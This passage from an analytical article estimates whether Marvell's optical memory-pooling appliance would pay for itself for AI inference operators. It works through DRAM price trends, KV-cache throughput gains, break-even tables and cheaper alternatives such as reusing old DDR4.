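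To support his claim of better productivity, Virk said that leading models achieve a "model flop utilization" below 30%. This measure is the arithmetic a model needs divided by the arithmetic the GPU could do at its rated speed. He concluded that about 70% of computing capacity sits idle waiting for data, but he didn't name the models or the test. He made the same point in the November interview that Anthony wrote up, and gave no measurement there either.

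GPU utilization below 30% is plausible, but that figure doesn't show how much a memory pool would help. Part of the idle time comes from decode, which depends on the speed of the GPU's own HBM, and the appliance doesn't change that speed. Utilization can also be a misleading target, because recomputing a lost KV cache may count as useful work. A server that loaded the cache from a pool instead could serve more users while its measured utilization fell.

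### What 32 TB of memory costs

DDR5 and HBM are both types of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and DRAM has become very expensive. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per gigabyte was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

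If server DDR5 cost about $4 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2025 and its price rose in line with the average, it reached $18 a year later. The research firm TrendForce forecast a further rise of 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, which would bring the price to about $20 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). The 256 GB sticks that the appliance needs usually cost more per gigabyte than smaller ones, so the rough estimates below use $20 to $40 per gigabyte.

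TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The modules use the older HBM3E, but they need so little of it that the HBM4 price is a reasonable substitute.

| Part of the appliance | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 TB of DDR5 | $640,000 | $1,280,000 |
| 1.15 TB of HBM | $28,000 | $51,000 |
| All memory | $668,000 | $1,331,000 |
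| Module chips, lasers, box, network cards and fibre | no public price | no public price |

The memory alone would therefore cost about $0.7 million to $1.3 million, not counting the technology that makes the appliance different. A large cloud company might pay less, because long-term contracts with price caps cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

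Marvell responds to concerns about price by saying that its design uses DDR for most of the capacity and HBM only for speed. 张 reports that Lazovsky said this would let customers expand capacity and bandwidth separately. Marvell's argument was stronger when DDR5 was far cheaper than HBM, but if the estimates above are about right, the shortage has removed much of that price difference.

Prices will probably keep rising until the second half of 2027, when customers can test the appliance. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to an increase of 8 to 31% over 2027, which would raise the low estimate for the DDR5 from $640,000 to between $690,000 and $840,000. The outlook for supply is less clear. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. However,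 Yicai reported that TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter.

The calculation also depends on the price of an eight-GPU server, assumed here to be $400,000 because actual prices vary with the GPU, the memory and the size of the order. Doubling that price would double the amount saved on each server the appliance replaced.

### Buying fewer GPUs for their memory

The recommendation model that Ding and Diep simulated is the clearest example of GPUs bought for memory capacity. Its 10 TB of embeddings would fill 128 GPUs with 80 GB each, which is sixteen servers, or $6.4 million at the assumed price. If two servers could handle the computing, an operator could buy them and an appliance for $1.5 million to $2.1 million, plus the unknown cost of the optical hardware.

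Most of this saving comes from moving the embeddings out of HBM, which doesn't require an optical pool. Five servers with 2 TB of ordinary memory each could also hold the 10 TB and would cost $2 million. The sixteen servers in the example could together hold up to 32 TB of ordinary memory, as much as the appliance. An operator that cares only about capacity could use much cheaper servers without GPUs. The appliance would have to be faster or easier to share than these alternatives.

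Language models offer less room for this kind of saving. An operator often buys extra GPUs because the model's weights and the caches of active conversations need to be in HBM. When Lazovsky made his remark in 2024, he was promoting optical chiplets that would give each processor 1.8 TB/s of total bandwidth. A GPU that shares a network card with seven others gets only 16 GB/s from the appliance, which is too little to replace HBM. The appliance can hold the caches of paused conversations, but operators can already keep those in server memory or on SSDs without buying more GPUs.

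### Getting more work from each GPU

A pool can also save money if GPUs spend less time recomputing caches and serve more requests. In Alibaba's test with 30% of the input cached, Beluga handled 29% more requests per second than vLLM alone, but only 8% more than Dynamo.

If those results held for sixteen servers with Marvell's appliance, a 29% gain would equal the output of about 4.6 extra servers, worth roughly $1.86 million. That would cover the memory even at the high estimate and leave more than $500,000 for the optics. An 8% gain would be worth only about $500,000, less than the memory would cost. Whether the appliance saves money therefore depends on what the operator already uses, since a company with well-tuned caching software has less to gain.

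Services that reuse nearly all of their input, such as coding agents, could see much larger gains, as Beluga did when its pool already held every prompt. Such a service could recover the cost quickly, unless its caches already fit in its existing memory. The 3.66-fold gain in Celestial AI's simulation is a poor basis for a budget because it depends on far more bandwidth than the appliance's ports can deliver.

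### Leaving less memory idle

Without a pool, an operator has to give each server enough memory for its own busiest moments. Servers rarely all reach their peaks at once, so some of that memory sits unused. A shared pool only has to cover the servers' highest combined demand.

In Pond, a 2023 paper on pooling memory for virtual machines in the Azure cloud, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues estimated that a pool would cut DRAM costs by 7% while keeping performance within 1 to 5% of local memory. Ding and colleagues cite the paper's finding that pools of 8 to 16 processor sockets provide most of the savings. A typical eight-GPU server has two sockets, so a pool of that size would connect four to eight servers, fewer than Marvell's appliance can. This suggests that a smaller pool, perhaps within a rack, could provide much of the benefit.

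Suppose that sixteen AI servers would each need 4 TB without sharing, or 64 TB in total. At $20 to $40 per gigabyte, a 7% saving would be worth about $90,000 to $180,000, or $5,600 to $11,200 per server. The appliance has one memory module for each server, so the saving per server would have to cover a module's chip, a network card, lasers and fibre, which seems unlikely.

KV caches may benefit more from pooling than virtual machines did. A server can delete a cache at any time and rebuild it later, and several servers can read the same copy. If sharing let 16 TB replace 32 TB, the saving would rise to $20,000 to $40,000 per server. But Marvell hasn't published a measurement of how much memory its appliance would save this way, and virtual machines use memory too differently for the Azure result to provide an estimate.

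### When the appliance would pay for itself

The appliance saves money if it costs less than the servers an operator no longer has to buy. If it lets a group of servers do 25% more work, for example, sixteen servers can do the work of twenty, and the operator avoids buying four. The gain needed to break even is:

break-even gain = (appliance + number of servers × card and fibre) / (number of servers × price of a server)

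Servers in the table cost $400,000 each. The first two rows include only the cost of the memory. The last row uses the high estimate and adds an amount equal to the memory's cost for the optical hardware and the sellers' profit.

| Total cost | 4 servers connected | 8 servers connected | 16 servers connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.67 million | 42% | 21% | 10% |
| $1.33 million | 83% | 42% | 21% |
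| $2.66 million | 166% | 83% | 42% |

If Marvell's claim of two to three times the output held for sixteen servers, the appliance would add as much output as 16 to 32 more servers, worth $6.4 million to $12.8 million. It would then pay for itself at almost any plausible price. But a gain of 10 to 20% might not cover the cost of the memory.

The results in some columns are harder to achieve than those in others. If the pool is split evenly, sixteen servers get 2 TB each, while four get 8 TB each. Connecting more servers spreads the cost but probably reduces the gain per server, unless their busy periods differ or they use many of the same caches. Combining the low cost per server of a full appliance with results from a single server that has the whole pool to itself would probably overstate the savings.

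Based on the two memory estimates, the single server in Marvell's simulation would have to produce 2.7 to 4.3 times its previous output to cover the cost of the memory alone. The paper gives no throughput figure for that simulation, so it doesn't show whether this is possible. An operator would also need to measure the gain against servers that already use their own memory and SSDs well.

Penguin's planned appliance would have half as much of each kind of memory as the larger version, according to EconoTimes. If eight servers shared it, its memory would pay for itself at a gain of 10 to 21%, the same as for the larger version with sixteen servers. With sixteen servers, the required gain would fall to 5 to 10%, but each server's share would be only 1 TB.

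Rising memory prices make it harder for the appliance to break even. An increase of $10 per gigabyte adds about $330,000 to the cost of the appliance, which contains about 33 TB of memory of both kinds, but only about $31,000 to the cost of a server with 3.1 TB of HBM and DDR5. Unless the appliance replaces at least eleven servers, higher prices add more to its cost than to the cost of the servers it replaces. A group of sixteen servers would need a gain of nearly 70% for the appliance to replace that many.

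The table leaves out electricity costs, which favor the appliance. Eight H200s can draw 5.6 kW, not counting the rest of the server, so each server avoided also saves power and cooling. But these savings depend on the appliance replacing servers, which again depends on the throughput gain.

### Cheaper ways to add memory

An operator could also put more DDR5 into the servers it already plans to buy. A server with 32 slots could hold 8 TB using the same 256 GB sticks, if its maker supports them. Adding 2 TB to each of sixteen servers would use the same 32 TB of memory as the appliance but no optical hardware. The appliance is the better choice only if sharing memory between servers is worth the extra cost.

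A copper pool, such as the 48 TB switch that Futurum describes, would need just as much new memory per terabyte of capacity as the optical version. The optical version would therefore have to be worth the difference in price between the links. It could be for an operator that needs to share caches between distant racks, but Marvell hasn't published prices that would allow a comparison.

Reusing old memory may be cheaper than either kind of new pool. Penguin plans a card that would use a Marvell Structera X controller to connect DDR4 sticks from retired servers to new servers. EconoTimes reports that the companies expect customers to qualify and deploy the card before the end of 2026, well ahead of the optical samples. If an operator already owns the sticks, reusing 2 TB of DDR4 per server avoids buying $40,000 to $80,000 of new DDR5. Each server would need enough cards and slots to hold the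 reused memory, but the operator would save money as long as the cards cost less than the new DDR5.

This approach has drawbacks. The card uses PCIe 5, so it can carry at most about 64 GB/s, half the rate that Marvell claims for its optical card. Only one server can use the memory. Older sticks also usually hold less, so 2 TB might take 32 sticks of 64 GB. But these limits may not matter much for a service that mainly needs to store paused conversations.

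Marvell sells the controllers needed to reuse old memory, so it doesn't argue against reuse. Will Chu, who runs the company's custom chip business, said that high memory prices were pushing cloud companies to rethink their designs, according to 张. Some of the demand for Marvell's CXL products comes from customers who want to attach old memory to new servers and use compression to double its effective capacity. That doubling may not apply to KV caches, which standard compression programs barely shrink. Chu said that companies were also considering flash as a cheaper way to add capacity. Flash would compete with the appliance too.

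### Lower cost per token or lower spending

Even if the appliance made each token cheaper, operators might not spend less in total. They could use the savings to serve more users, run larger models or offer longer conversations. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

Memory accounts for much of that growth. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of these companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. On those figures, spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. This gives cloud companies a strong reason to look for ways to use memory more efficiently, but it also makes them cautious about buying a product that consists largely of new DRAM.

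So far, record prices haven't stopped North American cloud companies from buying more memory. Yicai reports that they generally ordered additional server memory after they finished negotiating their long-term contracts. They would probably spend any savings on more capacity too.

Marvell's business depends on this growth. In the interview that 张 reported, Lazovsky called the current build-out the largest infrastructure investment in history and guessed that it would total $4.5 trillion by 2030. His interviewer forecast $12 trillion for all data center infrastructure, up from $10.7 trillion less than a quarter earlier.
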